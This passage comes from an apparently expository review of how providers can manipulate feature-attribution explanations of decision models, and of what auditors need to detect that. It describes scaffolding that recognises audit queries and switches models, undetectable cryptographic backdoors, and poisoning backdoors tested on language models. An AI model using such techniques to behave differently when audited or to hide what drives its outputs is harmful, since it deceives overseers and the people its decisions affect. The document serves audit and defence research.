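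Rawal and colleagues give two examples of attribution methods disagreeing about models that nobody manipulated. In the first, a random forest gave a patient a 0.235 probability of diabetes. The patient's age raised this probability according to SHAP, a family of methods that includes KernelSHAP, but lowered it according to Rule of Thumb. In the second, they transformed the data to remove the correlation between age and diabetes, then trained a new model. Rule of Thumb gave age almost no importance in this model, but SHAP and LIME gave it some.

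They treat the scores for age as mistakes by SHAP and LIME. This is right if the goal is to learn which features are related to diabetes. But a model can use a feature that doesn't correlate with the outcome on its own, for instance to correct for its effect on another feature. An auditor who wants to know what the model uses might therefore prefer the scores from SHAP and LIME.

Even a single explainer can give different results for equally accurate models. Rawal and colleagues re-examined an audit of Amazon's product rankings, in which journalists had trained a random forest to imitate the rankings. Rawal's team trained a second forest with different settings, and both were 69 percent accurate. A standard measure of overall importance attributed 1 percent of the total to a column of random noise in one forest and 23 percent in the other. SHAP's explanations also differed between the two.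 An auditor who compares a suspicious model with her own reference models has to allow for differences of this size.

Disagreement between explainers is weak evidence of manipulation unless the auditor knows how often it occurs with unmanipulated models. Suppose that two explainers disagree about the most important feature for 90 percent of manipulated models and 40 percent of unmanipulated ones, and that one model in 20 is manipulated. Only about 11 percent of the models on which the explainers disagree would be manipulated. An auditor can still use disagreement to choose which models to examine more closely, but not to decide which explainer to believe.

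Combining explainers might avoid this choice. Chauhan and colleagues planned to compare several combinations of LIME and KernelSHAP but reported results only for the product of the two scores. They chose multiplication partly because they believed that SHAP values lie between 0 and 1. In fact, SHAP values can be negative, like the refused woman's score of −1.38 in the running example. The product of two negative scores is positive, so the direction of a feature's effect can be lost.

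Multiplying the LIME and KernelSHAP scores also means that a model can hide a feature by fooling only one of the two methods. If LIME gives race a score of zero, the product is zero whatever the KernelSHAP score is. Chauhan and colleagues leave open whether the product explains unmanipulated models as well as LIME or KernelSHAP does.

### Providers who expect the test

None of these experiments included a provider who knew about the test and adapted to it. Carmichael and Scheirer used wrappers built only for LIME or KernelSHAP, as did Rawal and colleagues. Chauhan and colleagues did not build a query detector for their combined explainer, and Schneider and colleagues altered explanations using fixed rules, without adapting them to the detectors.

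Carmichael and Scheirer note that an explainer sends many similar queries in a row, so a provider could recognise the audit and use the innocuous model until it ends. If this model also answered the auditor's queries about real records, all the answers would be consistent and the test would find nothing. They suggest mixing queries about different people to make the pattern harder to recognise, but did not test this. The auditor's reference could also be the decisions that real applicants received, since the provider made those before the audit.

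A provider who expects to face Schneider and colleagues' tests could make smaller changes to the reported scores. If the reference models also give gender its true score, reporting half of that score adds a quarter as much squared difference as reporting zero. Halving the score might still be enough to move gender below other features in the ranking.

Rule of Thumb can miss a model in which gender matters only in combination with another feature. For example, a lender might approve only men with long employment and women with short employment. If all four combinations of gender and employment length are equally common, the lender approves half of each gender and half of each employment group. Neither feature predicts the decision on its own, so an additive model gives both a score of zero, even though changing any applicant's gender would reverse the decision. A table of approvals by both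 gender and employment length would reveal this, if the auditor knew which two features to combine.

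## What access manipulation and detection require

Whether a provider can adapt to an auditor's test depends on what the provider controls. A lender that runs its own model can change anything about it, but a company that sells trained models loses control of them once a customer installs them. An auditor's ability to devise a better test depends on what she can see. A refused loan applicant, for example, may see only one decision and one explanation.

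### What a manipulator needs

Noppel sorts attacks on explanations by whether the attacker changes an input, the training data, the model, or the whole system that produces predictions and explanations. The table covers only the last three classes, because changing an input does not alter the model. It also includes a method not yet described, data poisoning, in which the attacker alters the records that someone else trains on.

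| Manipulation | Class | Weights | Data | Compute | Knowledge of the explainer | Control of the serving system |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning | Dataset | No | Power to alter the training set | About 100 optimisation steps per batch | Explainer and the victim's training set-up | No |
| Logit shift | Model | Final layer | None | Negligible | That it explains single logits | No |
| Hand-built extra feature map | Model | All, and the architecture | None | Negligible | Explainer and the layer it reads | No |
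| Fine-tuning on an explanation loss | Model | All | Training data | One fine-tuning run | Explainer, though some false maps transfer | No |
| Merged facade | Model | All | Texts, possibly from another task | Training a small second network | That it uses local gradients | No |
| Backdoor with a trigger | Model | All | Training data | One fine-tuning run | Explainer | No, but someone must add the trigger to inputs |
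| Retraining against LIME | Model | All | Training data and altered copies | One training run | How LIME alters inputs | No |
| Scaffolding | System | No | A sample of real records | Training a small classifier | How the explainer alters records | Yes |
| Reordering scores | System | No | None | Sorting | None | Yes |

Data poisoning has so far been the least effective method. Noppel describes one attempt that surrounded chosen records with poisoned ones, which took considerable resources and changed the explanations of only a few records. He also describes a master's thesis in which the attacker altered every training batch so that ordinary training would move the weights as an explanation loss would. This worked in some settings, but it failed if the victim used a different model of graphics card or ordered the batches differently.

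A model's developer can use every method in the table. A supplier of pre-trained models controls the weights and the training data but not the customer's servers. It can fine-tune the model or add parts to it, but it can install a scaffolding only if the customer accepts the wrapper as part of the model. It also has to guess which explainer the customer will use.

An operator who runs someone else's model can wrap it or reorder its scores without seeing the weights, but cannot change the data the developer trained it on. Noppel therefore considers control of the system and control of the training data incomparable, with neither stronger than the other.

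A customer might try to remove a supplier's manipulation by training the model further. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that this can fail completely. A supplier can convert any neural network into one of similar size, with one more layer, that computes the same function. Gradient descent never changes the new network's weights, whatever the loss. Since the two networks agree on every input, false input gradients survive the conversion. However, the customer would notice that training has no effect.

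### A single explanation from a remote service

Applicants usually get explanations from the provider and cannot run an explainer themselves. Le Merrer and Trédan (2019), in *The Bouncer Problem*, compare the provider to a bouncer who turns people away for their skin colour but gives them another reason. They prove that a single explanation can never expose such a lie.

They assume a classifier $C$ with two outcomes and divide each input $x$ into legitimate features $x_l$, of which there is at least one, and discriminatory features $x_d$ that the provider wants to hide. The user can check that the explanation fits her own data and leads to the decision she received, but she sees nothing else. For each request, the provider computes the real decision and then finds a stand-in classifier $C'$ that uses only legitimate features and satisfies

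$$C'(x_l)=C(x)$$

The provider then explains the stand-in. A suitable stand-in always exists. For example, if the lender refused the applicant, the stand-in can be a classifier that refuses everyone with her exact legitimate features and approves everyone else.

Half of all legitimate classifiers refuse any given applicant, because each one that refuses her has an exact opposite that approves her. With two yes-or-no features, there are four kinds of applicant and 16 possible classifiers, 8 of which refuse her. The provider can choose any of these 8, whatever its real reason for refusing her was.

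The theorem does not guarantee a believable explanation. Le Merrer and Trédan acknowledge that a rule singling out one applicant amounts to the explanation "because it is specifically you". They therefore show how to forge explanations for decision trees, which classify people through a series of questions. The provider deletes every question about a discriminatory feature and keeps the branch the applicant would have taken, which leaves a real path through the tree without the forbidden questions.

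### Comparing several decisions

A provider that invents a new stand-in model for each person may contradict itself. Le Merrer and Trédan look for incoherent pairs, meaning two inputs with the same legitimate features but different decisions. A classifier has an incoherent pair exactly when it uses a discriminatory feature, so checking every possible input would always reveal whether it does. In their club example, two visitors who differ only in age, 49 and 62, get opposite decisions, though neither explanation mentions age.

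To see how many comparisons a user might need, they trained 30 small neural networks on German Credit. They treated four of the 24 features as discriminatory and, in each of 50 test profiles, replaced those features with the values from each of the other 49. The table shows how often the decision changed and how many pairs they say a user would have to test to be 99 percent sure of finding a change. The last column calculates that number from the average rate, assuming every pair has the same independent chance of revealing a change.

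| Features replaced | Decisions changed | Pairs needed, as reported | Pairs needed, from the average rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employment | 1.86% | 490 | 246 |
| Sex and status | 0.27% | 2,555 | 1,704 |
| Age | 1.40% | 368 | 327 |
| Foreigner | 2.27% | 301 | 201 |
| All four | 4.25% | 160 | 107 |

The reported counts are all higher, and their order is also unexpected. Employment changed more decisions than age, so it should need fewer pairs, but its reported count is larger than age's. The counts are best treated as rough estimates.

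These networks were hard to catch because the four features rarely affected their decisions. For the lender that decides by gender alone, the first pair of otherwise identical applications from a man and a woman would be incoherent. The test compares only decisions, so it works no matter how well the provider forges its explanations.

The main obstacle is getting the pairs. A woman cannot apply again as a man, and Le Merrer and Trédan point out that a service can limit the number of queries or recognise artificial profiles. The test also misses proxies. If the lender uses occupation to refuse women, and occupation counts as legitimate, no pair is incoherent.

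### Pooling explanations of real cases

Refused applicants could also pool their decisions and explanations, or a regulator could collect them. In *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024) calculated how many cases an auditor would need when working from such a collection. The auditor sees the provider's decision and explanation for each person in a random sample of the population, and cannot choose the inputs.

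They treat an explanation of the decision on $x$ as a simple rule $g_x$ that should hold in a region $R_x$ around $x$. An example is "applicants with an income below 20,000 and more than two debts are refused". The local loss is the share of real people in the region for whom the rule is wrong:

$$L(x)=\Pr\big[g_x(x')\neq f(x')\,\big|\,x'\in R_x\big]$$

The auditor sets a limit $\gamma$ on the local loss and wants to know what share of explanations reach or exceed it. The difficulty depends on the locality $\lambda$, which is the share of the population in the smallest region. If a region contains one person in a million, an auditor with 10,000 cases will almost never see a second person in it, so she cannot check the rule.

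Their lower bound makes this precise. Let $\varepsilon_1$ be the relative error the auditor accepts in the limit $\gamma$ and $\varepsilon_2$ the error she accepts in the estimated share. Suppose that both are below 1/48, that $\gamma$ is below 1/3, and that $\lambda$ is below $\varepsilon_2^2$. Suppose also that every possible record has at least one feature whose exact value other people have with probability zero, as a precise body weight might be. Then for any auditing method there are a classifier and an explainer for which the estimate is wrong with probability at least one third whenever the number of cases satisfies

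$$n\le\frac{1}{2592\,\lambda^{\,1-8\max(\varepsilon_1,\varepsilon_2)}}$$

The regions in this result are boxes, such as an income range combined with an age range, and the rule within each box gives everyone the same decision.

The data determine how small the regions must be. In an example by Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, people lie on three concentric spheres in $d$ dimensions, and the classifier separates the middle sphere from the other two. For a person on the outer sphere, any explanation that uses a linear rule within a ball either has a local loss of at least 1/6 or covers at most $3^{1-d}$ of the population. The table uses $3^{1-d}$ in the lower bound, with both tolerances at 0.01. The table only illustrates the scale, because the example and the lower bound concern different kinds of region.

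| Features | Share of people in the region | Cases that can still be too few |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 19,683 | 3 |
| 20 | 1 in 1.2 billion | 84,000 |
| 30 | 1 in 69 trillion | 2 billion |

The result covers the worst case, so some explainers with small regions may be easier to audit. With ten features, the bound is too weak to matter.

Large regions make auditing possible. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg describe a method that splits the cases in two and uses one half to test the explanations of the other. Apart from constants and logarithms, the number of cases it needs is

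$$\frac{1}{\varepsilon_2^2}+\frac{1}{\lambda\,\gamma^2\,\varepsilon_1^2}$$

If every region covers at least a tenth of the population, $\gamma$ is 0.2, and both tolerances are 0.1, this comes to about 25,000 cases. A national regulator might collect that many from a large bank, but a group of refused applicants probably could not.

The lender could pass this audit with explanations that hide the real reasons for its decisions. Suppose it refuses all women and approves all men, and 95 percent of nurses are women. The explanation "nurses are refused" is right for 95 percent of nurses, so its local loss is only 0.05, but the lender refused them because they are women. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg call a successful audit necessary but not sufficient for trust. Their framework covers LIME and gradient explainers but not Shapley values, which come without a stated region where they apply. They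 conclude that auditors need more access to the model.

### Free choice of queries

An auditor who can send a model any input can avoid stand-ins by running her own explainer. She can also switch the gender on an application, which applicants cannot do. If the model has only 12 yes-or-no features, she can send all 4,096 possible inputs and learn its output for each one, provided the model treats her queries like anyone else's. With 50 such features there are more than a quadrillion possible inputs, so she has to rely on a sample.

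In their survey *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, Popoola and Sheppard (2026) claim that explainers applied after training inherently cannot certify that a model reasons fairly, because fairness depends on what would happen if a person belonged to another group, and observed data cannot settle this without causal assumptions. This is convincing for an auditor who has only records of past decisions. An auditor who can query the model can at least observe the direct effect of changing the gender field, though not how gender has shaped an applicant's occupation or income. The survey also credits Anders and colleagues with proving that no axiomatic explainer can reliably tell fair models from unfair ones, but their theorem is about gradients and is much narrower.

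Goldwasser and colleagues give a firmer limit on what queries can reveal. Their first theorem assumes that there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Nearly all modern cryptography depends on this assumption. If it holds, a provider can plant a backdoor in any classifier so that nobody without a secret key can feasibly find even one input on which the original and altered classifiers differ.

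The backdoor uses digital signatures, which only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. The altered classifier treats one part of each input as a message and another part as a signature. If the signature is valid for the message, the classifier changes its output. Otherwise, it gives the same output as the original classifier. The provider activates the backdoor by changing a few inconspicuous digits of an input so that they form a valid signature.

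Suppose a random guess is valid with probability $2^{-128}$. An auditor who made a billion guesses a second for a billion years would have less than one chance in ten trillion of finding a valid one. LIME and KernelSHAP send only thousands of queries per explanation, so they would almost certainly receive only the original model's answers and compute the original model's attributions.

### Access to the weights

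The signature check cannot be detected from outside the model, but Goldwasser and colleagues did not try to hide it from someone who can read the model. The same is true of a scaffolding, and an auditor who takes one apart can test the biased model alone.

A provider can make such parts harder to recognise by turning them into network layers. Goldwasser and colleagues show that a four-layer network can verify signatures for some signature schemes. Building it into a larger network would add no depth. They prove nothing about whether this version resists inspection, so an auditor might still find it.

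A network fine-tuned to produce deceptive attributions has the same layers and connections as the original, with no added component for an auditor to find. The differences between the two networks' weights reveal little on their own, so the auditor has to use the weights to run tests, such as comparing explanations of logit differences with explanations of single logits, or projecting gradients onto the data manifold.

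Whether some test must succeed is a separate question, and the second theorem of Goldwasser and colleagues shows that for one kind of backdoor no feasible test does. It concerns networks with a single hidden layer of cosine units, called random Fourier features. The developer draws the hidden layer's weights at random and trains only the output layer. A dishonest developer draws them from a slightly different distribution that contains a secret direction. Adding the secret key to an input shifts every cosine by about half a period, and because

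$$\cos\!\big(2\pi(u+\tfrac12)\big)=-\cos(2\pi u)$$

every hidden unit changes sign and the decision flips. The change affects about $d^{\varepsilon}$ of the $d$ input features, where the developer can choose any positive $\varepsilon$. With 10,000 features and $\varepsilon=1/4$ that is about 10, if one ignores constants.

If certain lattice problems are hard in the worst case, no efficient algorithm can tell this network from an honest one, even with all the weights and the training data. Solving these problems means finding a nearly shortest vector in a high-dimensional grid, and much of the cryptography meant to withstand quantum computers relies on their difficulty. A similar construction for one hidden layer of rectified linear units relies on the assumption that finding a sparse pattern hidden in random data is hard in typical cases.

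Neither construction applies to the deep networks used in most of the attribution experiments, because both keep the hidden weights the developer randomly sampled and don't change them in training. Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether such a backdoor could survive if training also changed the hidden layer.

### What undetectable backdoors imply for attributions

These theorems concern backdoors that change predictions, but the second also has a consequence for attributions. An explainer that runs in a reasonable time can't expose this backdoor unless someone already has an input that activates it. If its attributions differed systematically between backdoored and honest networks on inputs the auditor can produce, she could use the difference to tell the networks apart, which the second theorem rules out.

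The same argument also limits the provider. Suppose honest training on the lender's records produces networks with a high score for gender. A network whose score for gender is falsely close to zero on ordinary applications would then not be undetectable in this sense, at least to an auditor who has the training records. The auditor could train honest networks for comparison and run the explainer on both, which would easily reveal the difference. The theorems therefore do not show that fine-tuned networks with false saliency maps can escape every test.

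A lender could still use such a backdoor to discriminate. It could train a network that ignores gender, plant the backdoor, and then, before applications reach the network, use the key to alter those from women it wants to refuse. The network's attributions on unaltered applications would correctly show no reliance on gender. To detect the scheme, an auditor would have to notice that the applications the network received were not the ones people submitted. Goldwasser and colleagues imagine a related case in which a dishonest training company sells loan applicants small changes to the requested amount that guarantee approval.

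Planting an undetectable backdoor takes more than control of the training data. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers attackers whose secret rule for activating the backdoor reaches the model only through the labels of poisoned examples. If a model can learn the rule from those labels in training, a defender with the weights and the same number of labeled examples can learn it by repeating the training. If the rule is too hard to learn, the attacker cannot install it this way.

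Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The attacker's success and the defender's reconstruction improved together when the secret rule was easy to learn, and both stayed at chance when it was cryptographically hard. Goldwasser and colleagues avoid this limit by tampering with the random numbers used in training. Kaneko's result is of limited help to an auditor, who needs examples that activate the backdoor and may have none. It also concerns recovering the rule rather than detecting that a backdoor exists.

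The weights are useful to an auditor only if the provider runs those same weights. Noppel mentions attacks on predictions that take effect only after someone compresses the model or stores its weights at lower precision, and expects similar attacks on explanations to be possible. An auditor should therefore examine the exact version in use and the software that runs it.

### Access to the original model and the training records

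An auditor can detect manipulation much more easily if she has the original model. She can measure fidelity, compare the two models' attributions input by input, and check whether both models respond the same way when she removes features. But a provider that trained its model dishonestly from the start has no honest original to hand over, and a provider that has one can claim to have lost it.

An auditor who has the training records can train her own reference model. She could reduce the usual variation between honestly trained models by using the provider's code and random numbers, but the poisoning attack that failed on another graphics card suggests that even small hardware differences can matter.

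A customer could ask the provider to prove that it ran the agreed algorithm on the agreed data, using protocols that Goldwasser and colleagues discuss. This would catch a provider that secretly added an explanation loss. But a provider can plant the backdoor in their paper while following the algorithm exactly, by tampering with the random numbers it uses, so the proof also has to cover those numbers. The customer can supply them, the provider can prove that it drew them properly, or several servers can generate them together, if at least one server is honest.

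Such proofs take considerably more work than the training itself. They also require an algorithm that both sides agreed on in advance. A customer who hires the provider for its expertise in designing the training has no independent standard for checking that training.

### Proof that an explanation is correct

Providers often refuse access to their models' weights because the models are valuable. *ExpProof* (Yadav, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) lets a customer verify an explanation without seeing the weights. The architecture is public. Before receiving any applications, the provider publishes a commitment, a string that fixes the weights without revealing them. It then sends each customer a decision, a LIME explanation, and a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that the provider computed the explanation from the committed weights but reveals nothing else about them.

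Because LIME's copies are random, a dishonest provider could repeat the sampling until it got an explanation it liked. Yadav and colleagues prevent this by making the copies depend on two random numbers, one that the provider commits to beforehand and one that the customer sends with her application, so that neither side can pick the copies.

The proof also checks a proposed solution to LIME's regression instead of repeating the whole regression, because solving it takes many steps and checking is easier. For any proposed solution, one can compute a lower bound on the best achievable error. If the solution's error is very close to that bound, the solution must be nearly optimal.

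Yadav and colleagues tested the system on three standard data sets with fully connected networks and random forests. For neural networks and standard LIME, a proof took at most 1.5 minutes to generate on a server with 64 processors, 0.12 seconds to check, and 13 kilobytes to store. That is practical for a loan decision, but the models tested were small compared with modern image and language models.

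The system defeats the forgery that Le Merrer and Trédan proved undetectable, because an explanation of a stand-in model would not match the committed weights. It also stops a provider from changing the model after an audit or choosing LIME's settings separately for each customer.

The proof does not stop a provider from committing to a manipulated model. If a network's weights cause LIME to produce misleading scores, the proof will confirm that those scores were computed correctly. A scaffolding is also a single function that applies the same rule to every input, so a commitment alone does not rule it out. The public architecture should reveal a separate detector, but the provider could train an ordinary network to imitate the scaffolding and commit to that network instead.

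A regulator could combine the proof with an inspection by examining the weights once, in confidence, and publishing the commitment to the model it approved. Customers could then verify that their explanations came from that model, though they would still depend on the regulator to recognise a manipulated model.

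## Evidence from people and from deployed systems

A manipulated model deceives only if someone reads and believes its attributions. Most of the experiments described so far measured success by a score or a rank and did not ask people what they concluded from the attributions. Of the studies with people described below, only the one by Pruthi and colleagues used a manipulated model. The others left the model unchanged and altered the explanation or its presentation.

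### A bail model that law students distrusted

Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019), in *How do I fool you?*, worked with records of about 32,000 US defendants released on bail. They asked 47 law students which of the 37 features a model should use to predict whether a defendant will flee or commit another crime. The students most often wanted to leave out race and gender and to include earlier jail terms and failures to appear in court. Lakkaraju and Bastani then built a model that used race and gender and ignored the two features the students wanted.

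The model was a short set of if-then rules, so people could read it. Lakkaraju and Bastani generated three other rule sets that imitated its predictions. An imitation can leave out race and gender and still be accurate, because other features correlate with them. Each of 41 students saw the model or one imitation, chosen at random, and said whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it.

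| What the student saw | Mentions race and gender | Mentions jail and court history | Agreement with the model | Would deploy it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model itself | Yes | No | 100% | 9.1% |
| First imitation | No | No | 97.3% | 70% |
| Second imitation | Yes | Yes | 98.9% | 10% |
| Third imitation | No | Yes | 98.2% | 88% |

Each percentage comes from only about ten people, and 9.1 percent is probably one student out of eleven. The percentages also don't quite match the total number of students. The first three imply groups of 11, 10 and 10, which leaves ten students for the last group, and 88 percent of ten is not a whole number. Chance could easily explain the gap between 70 and 88 percent, but the gap between 9.1 and 88 percent is too large for that.

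The students may have been unusually alert to race and gender because the same researchers had earlier asked them which features to leave out. Still, the second imitation included the features the students wanted, and nearly all of them rejected the model because race and gender also appeared. People who react like these students would also reject a model if its explanation listed race second. The scaffolding experiments counted race as hidden in such cases, so they may overstate how many people the attacks would deceive.

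However, a rule set can leave a feature out, while an attribution gives every feature a score. The study therefore does not show how small gender's score must be before readers ignore it.

Lakkaraju and Bastani also let six other students explore explanations interactively, for example by asking how the model treats defendants of different races. Only one of the six trusted the model. The group was tiny, but the result supports letting auditors ask their own questions.

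### Attention maps from a manipulated model

Pruthi and colleagues tested three graduate students who did not know about the research. The students read short biographies, each with a network's prediction of whether the person was a surgeon or a physician. Highlighting showed how much attention the network gave each word.

The students reviewed predictions on 50 biographies from each of three recurrent networks, all about 96 percent accurate. One network was trained normally, one with the penalty on attention to gender words, and one with a rival method that pushes the attention weights as far as possible from the original ones. The students said whether they thought gender had influenced each prediction. After each set of 50, they rated from 1 to 4 how well the highlighting captured what drove the predictions.

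| Network | Predictions judged to be influenced by gender | Rating of the highlighting |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 66% | 3.00 |
| Penalty on gender words | 0% | 2.67 |
| Weights pushed away from the original | 0% | 1.00 |

The third network usually put all its attention on a single uninformative word, and the students did not believe this explanation. The second network still highlighted plausible words such as "medicine". Giving a believable explanation therefore matters as much as hiding the sensitive feature.

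Three people are too few to say how often such highlighting would mislead others. The difference between ratings of 3.00 and 2.67 is one point in total across the three. The students' yes-or-no answers agreed almost perfectly, perhaps because they all just checked whether the software had highlighted a gender word.

Students who answered no were saying only that they had "no reason to suspect" an influence of gender, which is weaker than believing that gender played no part. Nobody also knows the right answer for each biography, because the gender words add only a few points of accuracy on this task. The fall from 66 percent to zero shows that the manipulation removed the students' suspicion, but not how many of their answers were wrong.

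### False explanations of unchanged models

Li and Yin (2024), in *Utilizing Human Behavior Modeling to Manipulate Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, used explanations much more like ordinary attributions. They recorded how 272 people made decisions after seeing a model's recommendation and a score for each feature. They then trained a small neural network on these records to predict people's decisions. Its predictions were correct 65 to 79 percent of the time, depending on the task. Finally, they searched for scores that would push people towards a chosen decision, such as guessing a high income for men and a low one for women.

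The search started from random numbers and did not use the model. The scores only had to add up to a total that supported the model's recommendation, so they had almost no connection to how the model worked. Li and Yin showed these false scores to 310 people and compared their decisions with those of people who saw LIME or SHAP scores with the same recommendations. They report that the false scores could make people's decisions significantly less fair, and that people generally noticed nothing wrong.

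Their aim was to bias the reader, whereas a lender would want to hide its model's bias. But both aims depend on people accepting attributions without question, and these participants apparently did.

Schneider and colleagues tested whether an explanation can make a false decision convincing. They showed crowdworkers film reviews that a classifier had labeled positive or negative. In some cases they reversed the label and showed the Grad-CAM map for the reversed label. After they removed people who answered too quickly or always gave the same answer, 140 of 200 participants remained. These participants rated their agreement that the label was correct on a scale from 1 to 5, averaging 3.74 for the classifier's real labels and 3.58 for the reversed ones.

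The difference is statistically significant but surprisingly small, since most people can tell whether a review is positive. Some participants may not have read the reviews carefully. Schneider and colleagues had no group that saw labels without maps, so it is unknown how much of the effect came from the maps.

Written explanations can have a similar effect. In *When AI Persuades*, Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2026) had a language model write persuasive explanations for wrong answers. More than 200 participants trusted these answers almost as much as correct ones with ordinary explanations. The most effective explanations combined citations or statistics with a neutral tone.

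Readers may also be poor judges of how much an explanation has taught them. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked 200 people to predict a simulated classifier's decisions from heatmaps over a time series. The heatmaps overlapped with the part that determined the decision by 100, 85, 70 or 55 percent. People predicted less accurately at 70 and 55 percent than at 100, while the result for 85 percent was inconclusive. Their ratings in the final survey correlated with their accuracy only when the heatmaps were fully correct.

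### Winning trust with accurate but irrelevant information

A provider may not need to falsify anything. In *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models*, Correll, Havens and Nourani (2026) showed 83 people a model that predicted every Black man would fail the US bar exam and everyone else would pass. Its accuracy of 93.7 percent sounds impressive but is lower than the 94.8 percent it would have reached by predicting that everyone would pass.

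All participants saw eight candidates with the model's predictions. One group also saw accuracy statistics. Another saw those statistics, charts of each candidate's features, and the real results of three similar candidates. The extra information was accurate but did not reveal the rule.

People who saw everything agreed with the model in 82.6 percent of cases, compared with 69.5 percent in the other groups. Their average trust rating was 25.3, compared with 16.8 in the group that saw the least. In that group, 12 of 28 people raised concerns about race or gender, more than in either of the others. Nobody described the rule correctly.

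Correll and colleagues deliberately left out feature importance scores, which would have exposed the model. A lender whose auditor did not ask for attributions could also leave them out, and this would be much easier than training a network to falsify them.

None of these experiments tested a professional auditor who ran LIME or KernelSHAP on a manipulated model. Participants judged explanations that someone else had prepared, and most had little reason to suspect deception. An auditor would probably be more suspicious but would also have to interpret many more explanations.

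### The search for a real case

A narrow search of news coverage up to late 2026 found no documented case of a provider altering a model to falsify its attributions. The search did not cover court records or regulators' enforcement files, which may contain one.

Even a thorough search that found no cases would be weak evidence that nobody does this, because a case can come to light only if someone looks for manipulation. Suppose that ten lenders use manipulated models, that auditors test one lending model in 50, and that their tests catch half of the manipulated models they examine. Each lender then has a 1 percent chance of being caught, and the auditors have about a 90 percent chance of catching none of the ten.

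Routine supervision may not include such a test. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises US national banks, has published a framework for examining banks' use of AI. The framework mainly concerns generative systems and agents, and older guidance still covers other models. According to Legal 500's *Hallucinated Fees And Rates As A Compliance Risk* (2026), one factor in the framework's illustrative scoring is whether a bank can trace an output to a rationale that meets its legal duties, such as telling applicants why it refused them. A false attribution can also supply a rationale, so an examiner would need another test to expose it.

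Popoola and Sheppard cite a 2022 proof that a provider can make an unfair model look fair even when everyone can see its predictions, as long as the auditor relies on explanations computed after training and does not inspect the model.

An auditor who found a false attribution would also have to show that it was deliberate, since honest lenders can give wrong reasons by mistake. American Banker's *Make sure math justifies machine learning-based lending decisions*, an opinion piece from the lending software company Zest AI, claims that most lenders find their reasons for refusal by removing one variable at a time, or replacing it with its median, and seeing how the score changes. It reports that, in a demonstration with three banks, removing variables gave the wrong reason every time, while Shapley methods gave the right one. Zest AI has a commercial interest in this claim, and Shapley methods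 can mislead too. But if such errors are common, a wrong reason is weak evidence that a lender manipulated its attributions.

Manipulation may also actually be rare. Few providers have to submit attributions to anyone, and those that do can often choose a favourable explainer or add reassuring information instead.

### The Volkswagen emissions software

A similar kind of cheating continued for years in the car industry before anyone documented it. According to the US Environmental Protection Agency's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*, Volkswagen, Audi and Porsche installed software in certain diesel vehicles that detected emissions tests and turned the full emissions controls on only during them. In normal driving, the cars emitted nitrogen oxides at up to 40 times the standard. US law defines such software as a defeat device and prohibits it.

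The EPA issued a notice of violation to Volkswagen on September 18, 2015. The California Air Resources Board's announcement, *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations*, lists four-cylinder diesel cars from model years 2009 to 2015. More than 480,000 cars came under scrutiny. Laboratory tests had therefore failed to expose the software for about six years, and a search for documented cases at Volkswagen during that time would have found none.

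Researchers at West Virginia University, working with the International Council on Clean Transportation, measured emissions on the road and found that the cars polluted far more in ordinary driving than in the laboratory. DieselNet's *US EPA, California notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act violations* reports that the two agencies uncovered the software after independent analysis. The EPA then told manufacturers that it would add tests for defeat devices. NACS's *EPA Will Road Test All New Vehicles to Check Emissions* (2015) says the agency would no longer rely on laboratory tests alone.

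Like the Volkswagen software, a scaffolding recognises a predictable test and changes its behaviour. In both cases, the measurements are accurate. The cars were clean in the laboratory, and LIME correctly summarises the answers it gets, most of which come from the innocuous model. The remedy is also similar, since an auditor can study decisions on real applicants, as Rule of Thumb does, or make her queries harder to recognise.

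But a road test measures a car's pollution directly, and no instrument can do that for a model's reliance on gender. A lender's real decisions may show that it refuses women more often, but to learn why, the auditor has to compare similar applicants, and there may be few of them. The EPA also had a numerical limit for nitrogen oxides, while auditors have no agreed score above which a model counts as using gender.

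Another difference is that researchers can buy or borrow a car and test it without the manufacturer's help, but they cannot do the same with a lender's model.

The comparison does not fit networks fine-tuned to give false attributions on every input. These networks don't need to detect a test, because they behave the same way during an audit as in ordinary use. The EPA's remedy would therefore not expose them.
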